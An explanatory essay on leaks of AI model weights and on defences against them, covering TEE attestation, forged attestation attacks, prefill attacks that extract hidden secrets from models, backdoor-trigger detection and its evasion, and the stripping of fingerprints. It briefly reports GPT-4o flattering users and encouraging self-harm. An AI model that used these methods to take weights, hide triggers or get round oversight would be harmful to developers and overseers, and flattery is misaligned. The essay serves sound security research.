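Mistral, a French AI company, gave a language model to a few customers to start working with them quickly. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted the model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of one of the customers had leaked it. The leaked copy had quantised (rounded) weights and a watermark, which might have let Mistral identify whose copy it was but did not stop anyone from using it.

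Mensch didn't say when the customer received the model, but he said its main training ended the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B. Mistral dates that release to 27 September 2023, so the customer had the weights for at most 123 days.

Mistral had agreements with a few companies, but the leak came from one employee. In the formula for leaks, *N* should therefore count everyone at a customer who can copy the file. After outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, though not to its weights, a security executive made the same point in Fortune (2026), saying that permission for 40 companies probably meant thousands of people could use the model.

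### An early copy and a break-in

Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan about five days before its planned public release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August 2022, and Nieman Lab gives 22 August as the release date. Before the release, 4chan users could already use the model to make pornographic fakes of celebrities.

NovelAI sold access to a model that draws anime-style pictures, but never gave customers the weights. On 6 October 2022, days after the image service opened, someone broke into NovelAI's systems and its source code leaked. A Hugging Face user, stopleakedmodel (2023), states in *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出* that the trained model also leaked, through unauthorised access to NovelAI's GitHub account and a second store of files. This anonymous complaint is weak evidence by itself,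 but hobbyists did share files that they identified as NovelAI's model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* did not count this as a confirmed theft of weights, perhaps because the evidence seemed too weak or because its assessment covered only leading general-purpose models.

### Claims from 2025 and 2026

No confirmed leak from 2025 or 2026 involves the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. News reports used "leak" for the loss of other material. OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) reports that a hacker broke into the music generator Suno and exposed source code and customer data, but it does not mention weights. The Claude Mythos leak of March 2026 exposed the draft announcement of the model, also called Capybara, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

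The Hugging Face page *numbat*, by an anonymous user called burner22, offers what is supposedly an unfinished version of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model, with about 14 trillion weights in 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes. Nobody has confirmed it. These figures work out at about 4.4 bits per weight, which is plausible for a compressed model, but a hoaxer could have chosen figures that fit. The uploader points out that the codename "numbat" appears in the leaked source code of Claude Code, but this is weak evidence because anyone could have read the name there. People who doubted the LLaMA leak could check it by running the model. That isn't possible here, because the page lists only the first of the 772 files, about 0.13% of the model.

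| Model | Who had the weights | How they got out | Time until the public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | unclear | reportedly posted on 4chan | about five days before the planned release |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | the company | an intruder | days after the service opened |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | approved researchers | one of them | 7 days |
| Miqu, January 2024 | staff at a few customers | one customer's employee | at most 123 days |

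### Why did small groups leak faster than phones?

LLaMA leaked sooner than researchers extracted the models on phones, even though far more people own an Android phone than had Meta's approval to access LLaMA. Researchers extracted SafetyCore's model four to ten months after launch and Apple's iOS 26.0 models within eleven months, but these extractions were not public leaks.

The recipients of LLaMA and Miqu were given readable files of models they wanted to work with. Few phone owners have any use for a model that detects nudity or sorts text messages. This difference in demand may explain as much about how soon the models leaked as the difference in protection does.

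As with Grimes's conspiracies, the known cases include only secrets that got out. Suppose ten customers each had Miqu for a third of a year. One leak in those 3.3 customer-years suggests a leak rate of 30% a year per customer. If twenty other developers each lent a model to ten customers for the same time without a leak, the rate would be one leak in 70 customer-years, or 1.4% a year. Nobody has counted these private arrangements, so the true rate could be near either figure.

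### Takedowns and altered copies

In its best-documented takedown request, Meta (2023) asked GitHub on 20 March 2023, 17 days after the torrent appeared, to remove Presser's download script. Because the notice alleged that most copies of the script broke the law in the same way, GitHub applied it to all 403 repositories in the network. Meta also asked Hugging Face to take down a page that used LLaMA. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, asked Meta and the page's owner to explain their positions publicly. Neither website could delete the files from the computers of people who used the torrent. Meta's requests relied on copyright, and it is not settled whether copyright covers weights, which a computer calculates largely from other people's writing.

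Mensch took the opposite approach with Miqu, commenting on its Hugging Face page to suggest that the uploader "might consider attribution". In the discussion that followed, users praised Mistral for this and asked for the original weights. Some had already converted the rounded weights back to a more precise format, which makes further training easier, but others pointed out that the originals would still be better.

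Changes like these make a leaked model harder to trace. Altering a single weight changes the model's hash, so it no longer matches the original's, and hobbyists often blend the weights of several image models into a new one. The complaint about NovelAI appeared on the page of another model, endlessMix, apparently because the complainant suspected it contained some of NovelAI's weights.

Legal pressure works better on people who can be identified. In May 2026 the Heretic software project removed altered versions of Meta's Llama models from its own pages after a legal notice, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Meta had released those models under a licence, so the dispute was about terms of use. But in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safety limits removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to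 be hosting a load of models*. It had since taken down one that its makers marketed for cyberattacks.

The LLaMA leak also added to a wider argument about whether companies should publish their models, as Fortune (2023) reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies gave up more and more control. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and, a year later, Llama 3.1 405B, which its product director discusses in Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*. When Meta released the 30-billion-weight Muse Glimmer in September 2026, Willison (2026) described the company as releasing open weights again, with a simpler licence than the Llama models had. The leak probably influenced these decisions less than competition did. Meta had wanted researchers to use LLaMA from the start, and publishing its successors brought in far more users than approving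 applications one by one.

### Why can't a developer cancel leaked weights?

Cancelling a disc key or login credential works because its holder still needs new discs or access to a server. A developer can't cut off someone who has a model's weights and the code to run them, because that person needs nothing more from the developer.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI kept GPT-4o on its own servers, so it could switch everyone back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. A developer can't recall a leaked model either. Whoever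 runs it can also switch off any separate filters for harmful requests and train the model further until it stops refusing them.

### Who can use a leaked model, and for how long?

The day after the LLaMA leak, one user had the smallest version running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. A high-end gaming card has enough memory for that. Presser wrote that the largest version would run on a single A100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so fitting the 65 billion weights requires rounding them to about one byte each. Miqu's weights had already been rounded. One user in the Hugging Face discussion ran Miqu without a graphics chip, on a rented server costing $30 a month, and got answers to short requests in under a minute. Kimi K3 is far too large to run on machines like these.

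Users also need to know how to run the model well. Most of the first people to try LLaMA thought it was poor. Presser traced this to the settings in Meta's code, which made the output too random and let the model repeat itself endlessly. He changed them and found the results close to GPT-3's, then one of OpenAI's best-known models. So it took a few days after the leak for people to see how good the model was.

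A thief who stole the weights of an unpublished design without any code would find them harder to use. In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed that rebuilding the missing parts could take from many months to millions of years of one person's work, depending on how novel the design was. But participants also thought that somebody able to steal the weights could probably steal the code too.

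A leaked model loses much of its value once people can legally download something as good. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a frontier model leaked four months after its release, the public would have it about two to eight months before an open model caught up. On some tasks, open models may not be behind at all. Moonshot reports that its open model Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

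A developer may also call a leaked model old while the public still finds it impressive. Mensch called Miqu old, but The Decoder reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published. Mistral released a more capable model, Mistral Large, on 26 February 2024, about four weeks after the leak. Newer models reduce what a competitor can gain from an old one, but a leaked model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so years later.

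### Thefts that nobody noticed

Trusted recipients leaked both models on RAND's short list, LLaMA and Miqu. RAND counts one of them only "arguably", presumably Miqu, which was a lower-precision copy of a model that its maker considered out of date.

Known leaks don't show that recipients are the main danger, because other thefts may go undetected or undisclosed. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribery to armed break-ins, and warns that estimates based only on detected attacks will be too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders typically stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

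Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. It would do better to use the model quietly. The dates of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks are known because the people who posted the models wanted others to have them.

RAND expects the size of frontier models to help against theft, since a developer can watch for terabytes of data leaving its network. Such monitoring would not have stopped the LLaMA leak, because the files left Meta through a download link that Meta had issued, and the transfer would have looked like any other approved researcher's download.

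## Can encryption and secure hardware protect weights on other people's machines?

Meta gave researchers unprotected LLaMA files, so anyone who downloaded the leaked copy could run it. A developer can encrypt the weights it distributes, but the recipient's machine still has to decrypt them to run the model.

*Encryption at rest* keeps the weights file encrypted until the machine needs it. It adds little overhead and protects the weights on a stolen disk or in a lost backup. It doesn't stop the machine's owner from copying the decrypted weights out of memory, as researchers did with phone apps.

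*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, without decrypting them, and produce an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at up to 10,000 times, and *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000. Over that second range, an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. The developer would also have to decrypt every answer, so the model couldn't work offline. The defences that are fast enough to use rely on hardware that stops its owner from reading the weights, on disguising the weights, or on never putting them all in one place.

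### Shielding part of a model on a phone

Most phones have a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory even the phone's operating system isn't supposed to read. A developer could run the whole model there, but the TEE has little memory, so the software must move the model in piece by piece. The TEE also can't use the phone's graphics chip. Figures in *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) imply that a model running entirely in a TEE takes roughly 20 to 40 times as long as an unprotected one.

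Engineers have also tried protecting only part of the model. DarkneTZ puts the last layers (stages of the network's calculation) in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and leaves the others in ordinary memory. An attacker can copy the exposed layers and may then need to retrain only the missing ones.

ShadowNet instead disguises the weights of the main layers, so that the phone can do the heavy multiplication outside the TEE and keep only the simpler steps between those layers inside. But disguised weights can retain patterns from the originals. If a system multiplied the weights 2, 4 and 6 by a secret number, 3, the results would be 6, 12 and 18, which are still in the ratio 1:2:3. An attacker who suspected that the developer had started from a public model could look for the same ratios in that model. ShadowNet's transformation is more complicated than this, but Mao and colleagues report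 that later researchers still inferred information about the weights from patterns in the disguised ones.

The Amulet system disguises every layer with random numbers that only the TEE knows. It uses large tables of numbers, but single numbers can show the idea. Suppose a weight is 6. The TEE picks two secret numbers, 2 and 5, and stores 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 in ordinary memory instead of the weight. When the user enters 4, the TEE sends 4 × 2 = 8 to the graphics chip, which multiplies it by 15 and gets 120. The TEE divides this by 5 and gets 24, the correct result of 4 × 6.

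The TEE handles only the input and the final output, so its work for each request doesn't grow with the model. In tests, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model. Mao and colleagues also prove mathematically that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, as long as nobody can see inside the TEE. But the models they tested were small. One of the larger ones was GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

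*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is much faster, but its protection is weaker. Any table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, some much stronger than others. LoREnc removes the strongest patterns, normally four, from each table and moves them into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model for a particular task. It keeps part of the adapter in the TEE as a key. With the key, the model works as well as before and needs less than 1% more calculation. When GPT-2 ran without the key, it continued a sentence by endlessly repeating the letter "a" and a quotation mark.

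The team also tried to repair a protected image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by training it further without the key. They scored how well its pictures matched their descriptions:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.267 |
| Protected, without the key | 0.118 |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 0.159 |
| After training on 10,000 examples | 0.211 |
| After training on 100,000 examples | 0.231 |

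Ahn and colleagues describe the last result as far below the original, but the attack had recovered about three-quarters of the lost score after only one pass through the examples, and the score was still rising. They don't claim that recovery is impossible, and they don't analyze theft of the key.

Amulet and LoREnc both depend on the phone's TEE, and an attacker would have to break into only one phone.

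### Confidential computing on servers

Servers have much larger TEEs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the server, so the software managing the server can't read it. Nvidia's AI chips, starting with the H100, extend this protection under the name *confidential computing*. A customer or cloud company can then host a model without seeing its weights, as long as no one breaks the TEE's protection.

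Before releasing the weights, the developer has to know that it is dealing with a real TEE. *Attestation* is meant to prove this. On Nvidia's chips it works as follows:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a different secret into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware, the software built into it, to produce an *attestation key*.
3. The chip uses this key to sign a report containing hashes of its firmware and settings.
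4. A verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates leading back to Nvidia. It also asks Nvidia whether any of the certificates has been revoked, and compares the hashes with approved values.
5. If everything matches, the developer's server can send the key that decrypts the weights.

The server's main processor produces a similar report, which leads back to Intel or AMD.

Nvidia keeps many of the details private, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the system from patents, public code and experiments on an H100. They explain that data must be unencrypted in the chip's own memory for the chip to compute with it, and that access controls keep outsiders from reading that memory. Jain and colleagues describe it the same way. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*,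 write that the weights stay encrypted even in the chip's memory, but they measured only speed and assumed the system was secure.

An attacker would have to open the chip's package to read the memory directly, and would risk destroying the chip. The system isn't designed to withstand such an attack. Gu and colleagues also found that the link between the processor and the AI chip revealed some details about commands and the sizes of data transfers, which is far less serious than exposing the weights. But they couldn't assess the traffic of CUDA, Nvidia's main programming software, because its code is closed.

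The loss of speed is usually modest. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4–8% on the H100, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5–20.2%. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 1–3% with carefully adjusted software but 30–40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing small losses, but they report the large ones too.

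### What can an attacker do with one attestation key?

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board between the server's processor and its memory. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, put the cost of the board at under 50 euros. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that its equipment cost less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000.

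The attacks exploit the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still see when a value recurs, and can sometimes work out a secret from this. Intel's older TEE for home computers changed the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. The server versions dropped this feature so they could protect up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't fix existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic either.

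Chuang and colleagues used their equipment on a fully updated Intel server to extract the key that vouches for its attestation keys. They could then sign a report for any computer stating that it was running approved software inside a TEE. They also showed that they could present an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Using both methods, they ran AI software with no protection and still passed the Intel and Nvidia checks.

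A developer's server receives only the report and its signature, so it can't detect the forgery and would send the decryption key to the attacker's unprotected computer. With the signing key from a single server, the attacker could make any number of computers look genuine until Intel revoked that key. Each server has its own signing key, as each Blu-ray player did, but every genuine server receives the same weights. One forgery is therefore enough to get them.

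An attacker may not need to forge a report. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers all keep the same master key in their TEEs. They took a different key directly from one computer's TEE and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. A developer that puts identical weights in many TEEs runs the same kind of risk.

The newest type of Intel processor in the TDX attack launched in December 2023, less than two years before the break was published. AMD's EPYC Milan processors came out in March 2021, about five years before *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how to extract the root secret behind their attestation keys. That attack uses software alone, so guarding the building wouldn't be enough to stop it.

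Neither Intel nor AMD treated the memory attacks as flaws to fix. Intel pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had said that its memory encryption gives only limited protection against someone with physical access. Intel maintained this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD ruled out a fix for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves [TEEs] are supposed to secure against."

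Intel and AMD stated the limits in advance, but Schneier is right about what many buyers expect. In a cloud company's guarded data centre, a TEE still protects the weights from many remote intruders and from staff who have no access to the hardware. But a customer who runs the model on its own server has the hardware access that the attacks require.

Some services have responded by accepting attestation only from particular processors in places they trust. This would stop an attacker from using a key taken from a second-hand server, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest customer whose own server is on the approved list. The developer would know which customer to suspect if the weights became public, but according to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace on the server.

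### Scrambling and splitting the weights

Jain and colleagues' system, CloakLM, also works on rented servers without confidential computing. Programs that run models usually store the weights in long, regular blocks, so someone who captures the raw memory contents can tell where each layer begins. In an earlier attack called Hermes, researchers rebuilt a network exactly by recording traffic between the processor and the AI chip.

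CloakLM shuffles the weights among memory locations, and only the software running the model has the map. CloakLM also limits how fast a thief can copy data through the link to the chip. The model runs at almost normal speed. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A thief who captures the entire memory still has all the weights, though in the wrong order. Anyone who takes over the operating system can also read the map, so CloakLM would give little protection on a server whose owner controls its software.

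Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, avoid having the complete weights in any one place. Their method is for people who pool their computers over the internet to train and run a model. Each computer holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every part. To prevent this, neighbouring computers regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. If each part were a single multiplication, two changes might look like this:

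| Stage | Computer A multiplies by | Computer B multiplies by | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| After the first change | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| After the second change | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |

An attacker who copied A's part after the first change and B's part after the second would get 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 instead of 12. The real method uses large random tables in place of the factors 2 and 5, and the computers discard the tables after each change.

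Long and colleagues tested the method on language models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. With a change every 30 seconds, answers took 3% longer, and the computers needed 10% more memory on their graphics chips and 0.1% more network capacity. Training took 1.6% longer. An attacker who joined parts from different times and retrained the result needed at least 60% of the text required to train a model from scratch. But training a model this small is fairly cheap, and the percentage could differ for a large one.

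The attacker's other option is to collect all the parts before they change too much. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

(*T* − 2) × (3*pR*)^*S*

where *T* is the number of changes, *p* is the share of the computers that the attacker controls, *R* is the number of computers holding each part, and *S* is the number of parts. Suppose that the attacker controls 1% of the computers and the model has ten parts. If two computers hold each part, the chance over a year of changes every 30 seconds is less than one in a million. If ten computers hold each part, the formula gives about 6, which means that the attacker would almost certainly succeed. (It treats every change as a new chance, so it probably overestimates the attacker's speed.) Adding computers to serve more users can therefore ruin the protection unless the group also splits the model into more parts.

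This method can't protect a model that has to run on a single phone or without a connection. It also fails if the people holding the parts combine them.

### What does theory allow?

Cryptographers have asked whether software alone could hide how a program works. An ideal *obfuscator* would rewrite a program so that someone who has its code learns no more than someone who can only send it inputs and see its outputs. In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can do this for every program. They constructed programs that reveal a secret when given, as input, a program that behaves the same way they do. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can therefore get the secret by running the program on its own code, which someone who can only send inputs doesn't have.

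These programs were designed to defeat obfuscation, and the proof doesn't rule out hiding a particular kind of program, such as a neural network. It also doesn't rule out a weaker goal called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. This means that if two programs of the same size always give the same results, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have since shown how to achieve this under widely accepted assumptions, but their methods are far too slow for a large model.

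Hiding the weights would also not stop people from sharing and running the obfuscated program. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose a scheme called OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal), in which a model works only with the owner's permission. Before each use, the user's computer sends the owner a short code calculated from the input. If the owner approves, they return a signed token valid only for that input. Without the right token, the model gives a poor answer.

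If the program simply checked the token and then ran the ordinary model, an attacker with the code could delete the check. The developer must therefore build the check into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscation would make this possible if nobody can forge the tokens. For now, OML has to rely on ordinary code scrambling (which has no proven security), a TEE, homomorphic encryption, or some combination of these, so it shares their weaknesses. The user also has to contact the owner for every input, which removes one of the main advantages of a local model.

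Even a perfect check would have a limit, because an attacker can use permitted answers to train a copy. Cheng and colleagues show that the number of answers needed is at most roughly proportional to

(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where *d* measures the complexity of the model, ε is the average squared error that the attacker will accept, and δ is the chance that the copy is worse than that. An attacker who wants half the error may need about four times as many answers. The owner would have to limit the number of permissions accordingly, and users could get around a limit per person by pooling their answers.

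OML 1.0 is the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready for use. The owner publishes working weights that anyone can run, but hides fingerprints in them to catch companies that offer the model without a licence.

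## Can a phrase or fingerprint trained into the weights stay secret?

The fingerprints in OML 1.0 provide what Cheng and colleagues call "next-day security", meaning the owner can't prevent unlicensed use but may catch it afterwards. Developers could also train a different fingerprint into each customer's copy to show whose copy leaked, or train in a special phrase that the model could use to recognise messages that really come from its developer. All these secrets are vulnerable because the model must react to them, which means every copy contains whatever recognises them.

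### Honesty tags

Lukas Finnveden proposed such a phrase in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. He thinks AI systems may one day have goals their developers didn't intend, and he wants companies to be able to make deals with them, such as paying a model to reveal those goals. But companies routinely test models with invented scenarios, so a model would have good reason to doubt any offer. Finnveden suggests a company choose an "honesty string" and promise never to lie to a model in a conversation that contains it.

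*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a sample policy in which a company would put true statements between an opening and a closing tag. The company would train its models to know what the tags mean and to distinguish them from near-copies with different spacing or capitals. Only a few administrators could use the tags, and software would remove them from anything a user typed. The draft allows falsehoods between the tags only in pretraining data and in tests of models that must cope with any input and have learned not to rely on the tags.

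The draft leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give a model more evidence that the policy is real, but it would also help users put the tags around lies. Those users would still have to get past the filter, so the policy doesn't depend on secrecy. Finnveden originally proposed announcing the string so that models would learn it from public text.

Someone who runs the model on their own machine has no filter to get past. For such cases, Forethought suggests that the company make misuse harder where it can, discourage it, and train the model to understand how weak the enforcement is. Such a model has little reason to trust the tags. Keeping the tags secret would do little to protect that copy, because a person with the weights can retrain it to believe almost anything. Secrecy matters more for the other copies, because if they all use the same tags, someone who finds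 them in a phone can try them on the developer's servers, where only the filter would stop them.

A digital signature would avoid this problem. The model would contain only a public key, and the private key would stay with the developer, as Sony's did. But Finnveden knows of no signature scheme that a language model could check within its own calculations. The model would need an outside tool, which the developer could tamper with. Forethought sees the same difficulty in publishing only a hash of the tags.

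### Making a model give up a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying having it. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various extraction methods.

| Model | Secret | How the model got it | Success when the attacker began the answer |
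|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | a word, such as "gold" | 300 conversations that hinted at the word without using it | low |
| User gender | whether the user is male or female | 500 answers that suited one gender | over 90% |
| Side constraint | an instruction, such as to reply in Polish | in code in each prompt, after 43,000 examples of obeying such codes | over 90% |

The most effective methods were *black-box*, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. In a *prefill attack*, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In a variant, the model continues the user's side of the conversation, where its secrecy training may not apply. Asking directly worked much less well, as did showing the model many examples of an assistant revealing secrets. Prefilling did poorly on Taboo because training had strongly suppressed the English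 word, but success rose notably when the attacker also asked for the word in another language.

*White-box* methods examine the numbers inside the model as it runs. One of them, the logit lens, shows which words the model favours partway through its calculation. These methods helped the auditor in most settings, but less than prefilling did. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little for these methods to detect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a later method that trains one language model to answer questions about another's internal numbers. It reports that this method beat the other white-box tools on all three secrets and at least matched the best black-box method on two.

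Having the weights helps an attacker even with black-box attacks, because someone who runs their own copy can write part of the model's answer, which a company can prevent its users from doing.

The percentages don't directly apply to a fingerprint or an honesty tag. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and random guessing would have been right half the time in the gender test. The three models' ordinary answers also depended on their secrets, whereas a trigger phrase isn't used until someone enters it.

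### Finding a trigger phrase

One way to look for a trigger is to let the model write freely and see whether it repeats text from its secret training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that a scanner built on this idea detected 36 of 41 models with hidden triggers and raised no false alarms. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model that reacted to obsessive talk about fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the reaction. An honesty tag is probably easier to find because, unlike this trigger, it has fixed wording that the model can memorise.

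Khilar looks for the phrase without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the public model that somebody retrained to make the suspect, and works as follows:

1. Subtract the public model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what the retraining changed.
2. For each token (a word or piece of a word), calculate how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it.
3. Do the same for several harmless retrained versions of the public model, to learn what is normal for that token.
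4. Pick the token that is furthest above normal.

If a token's score in the harmless versions averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a score of 20 in the suspect model is five standard deviations above normal. The method must compare each token with its own normal level because retraining tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, on two models with about 360 million weights each.

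Whoever plants the phrase can defeat this test. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty for scoring high on the test, and the method then picked out the wrong token every time, though the triggers worked as well as before. The right token still ranked first in at least one part of each model, so a list of ten candidates would have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would cause, or tried the full method on large models.

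This kind of search is also harder for a person who takes a company's own model from a phone, because they usually have no unmarked version to subtract from it. Cryptographers have proved, under certain assumptions, that the builder of some types of network can hide a trigger that no efficient test of the weights will detect. Those proofs cover much simpler networks than modern language models.

### Do fingerprints survive?

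The usual fingerprint is a set of secret questions with unusual answers. If the owner suspects that a service runs on a stolen model, it asks the questions and counts the matches. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. They set aside the likeliest words, which together make up 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next *k* at random. An unrelated model should then give the chosen answer at most once in *k* tries. If the owner asks *M* questions and claims the model only when more than *m* answers match, the chance of a false claim is at most

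exp(−2(*m* − *M*/*k*)² / *M*)

With *k* = 3, 100 questions and a threshold of 60 matches, this is less than one in a million.

Each check gives away part of the secret, because the owner has to send the questions to the suspect, who can record and block them or retrain the model to remove the fingerprints. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), an attacker who knew half of the fingerprints could retrain the model until it no longer gave any of those answers. An owner therefore needs many fingerprints. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 into a model with 8 billion weights without much loss of quality. When they inserted 8,192 and then trained the model on other data, more than 60% survived.

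A thief may unintentionally damage a fingerprint by fine-tuning the model (training it further) or merging it (combining its weights with those of a similar model). Tests of how much survives often disagree. *DNF* (2026) found that an older method called instructional fingerprinting still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured 70–80% for the same method on one model and 0% on two others. *DNF* also found that instructional fingerprints resist merging, but in *KinGuard* (2026) merging quickly erased them. The mark in *ForgetMark* (2026) resists merging but fades as fine-tuning continues. Most of these papers present a new fingerprint that does best in the authors' own tests, so the rankings deserve some suspicion.

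Hong and colleagues make their fingerprint, SimPrint, tolerate damage. They use 192 ordinary questions, each with two plausible answers that stand for 0 and 1, and edit the model so that its answers spell out the owner's name in code. The answers form 24 groups of eight. Eight groups would be enough to hold the name, and the other 16 are spare. The owner can recover the name as long as

2 × (wrong groups) + (unreadable groups) ≤ 16

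so five wrong groups and six unreadable ones would do no harm. SimPrint worked every time after fine-tuning, merging and two ways of shrinking the model. When Hong and colleagues merged one of their three test models, Qwen3-8B, none of five older fingerprints scored above 4.1%.

SimPrint's owner must also register a hash of the name and the secret key with a timestamping service before releasing the model. Otherwise, a dishonest claimant could query anyone's model and then choose which answers count as 0 and which as 1 so that they spell the claimant's own name.

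Deliberate removal is a harder test. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the secret questions. It trains a fingerprinted model on 300 questions paired with unrelated answers, which breaks the link between the secret questions and their answers, then repairs the model with 600 normal examples. In tests of three types of fingerprint on each of three models with about 7 billion weights, the share of secret questions that produced their secret answers fell from 100% to 0%. After the repair, the three versions that had carried instructional fingerprints were worse at predicting text than before the attack, while the other six were better.

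A dishonest host can also interfere with a model's answers without changing its weights. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tried this against ten fingerprinting methods in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* The host knew how each method worked but not the secret questions. For nine of the methods, including the one from *Scalable Fingerprinting*, 94–100% of the checks failed, and the models usually lost less than a tenth of their usefulness. For the tenth, 65% of the checks failed. That method spreads a faint statistical pattern over many answers, so the owner doesn't need the model to give particular answers.

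Nasery, Contente and colleagues recommend questions that look natural and checks that don't require an exact answer. SimPrint, which came out a year later, has both features. It survived a merge, but that doesn't show it would survive a host like this one.

### Marking each customer's copy

To trace leaks, a developer puts different fingerprints in each customer's copy and records which customer received which. If a leaked copy turns up, the developer checks it for each customer's fingerprints. Mistral may have watermarked the copy that became Miqu for this purpose. A match shows whose copy leaked, but not whether the customer, an employee or an intruder leaked it.

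If each customer's copy has a different fingerprint, two customers can defeat a simple version of the scheme by comparing their copies' answers. Suppose a secret question gets an odd answer from Anna's copy and a normal one from Ben's. If they run both copies and refuse to answer whenever the two disagree, neither fingerprint shows.

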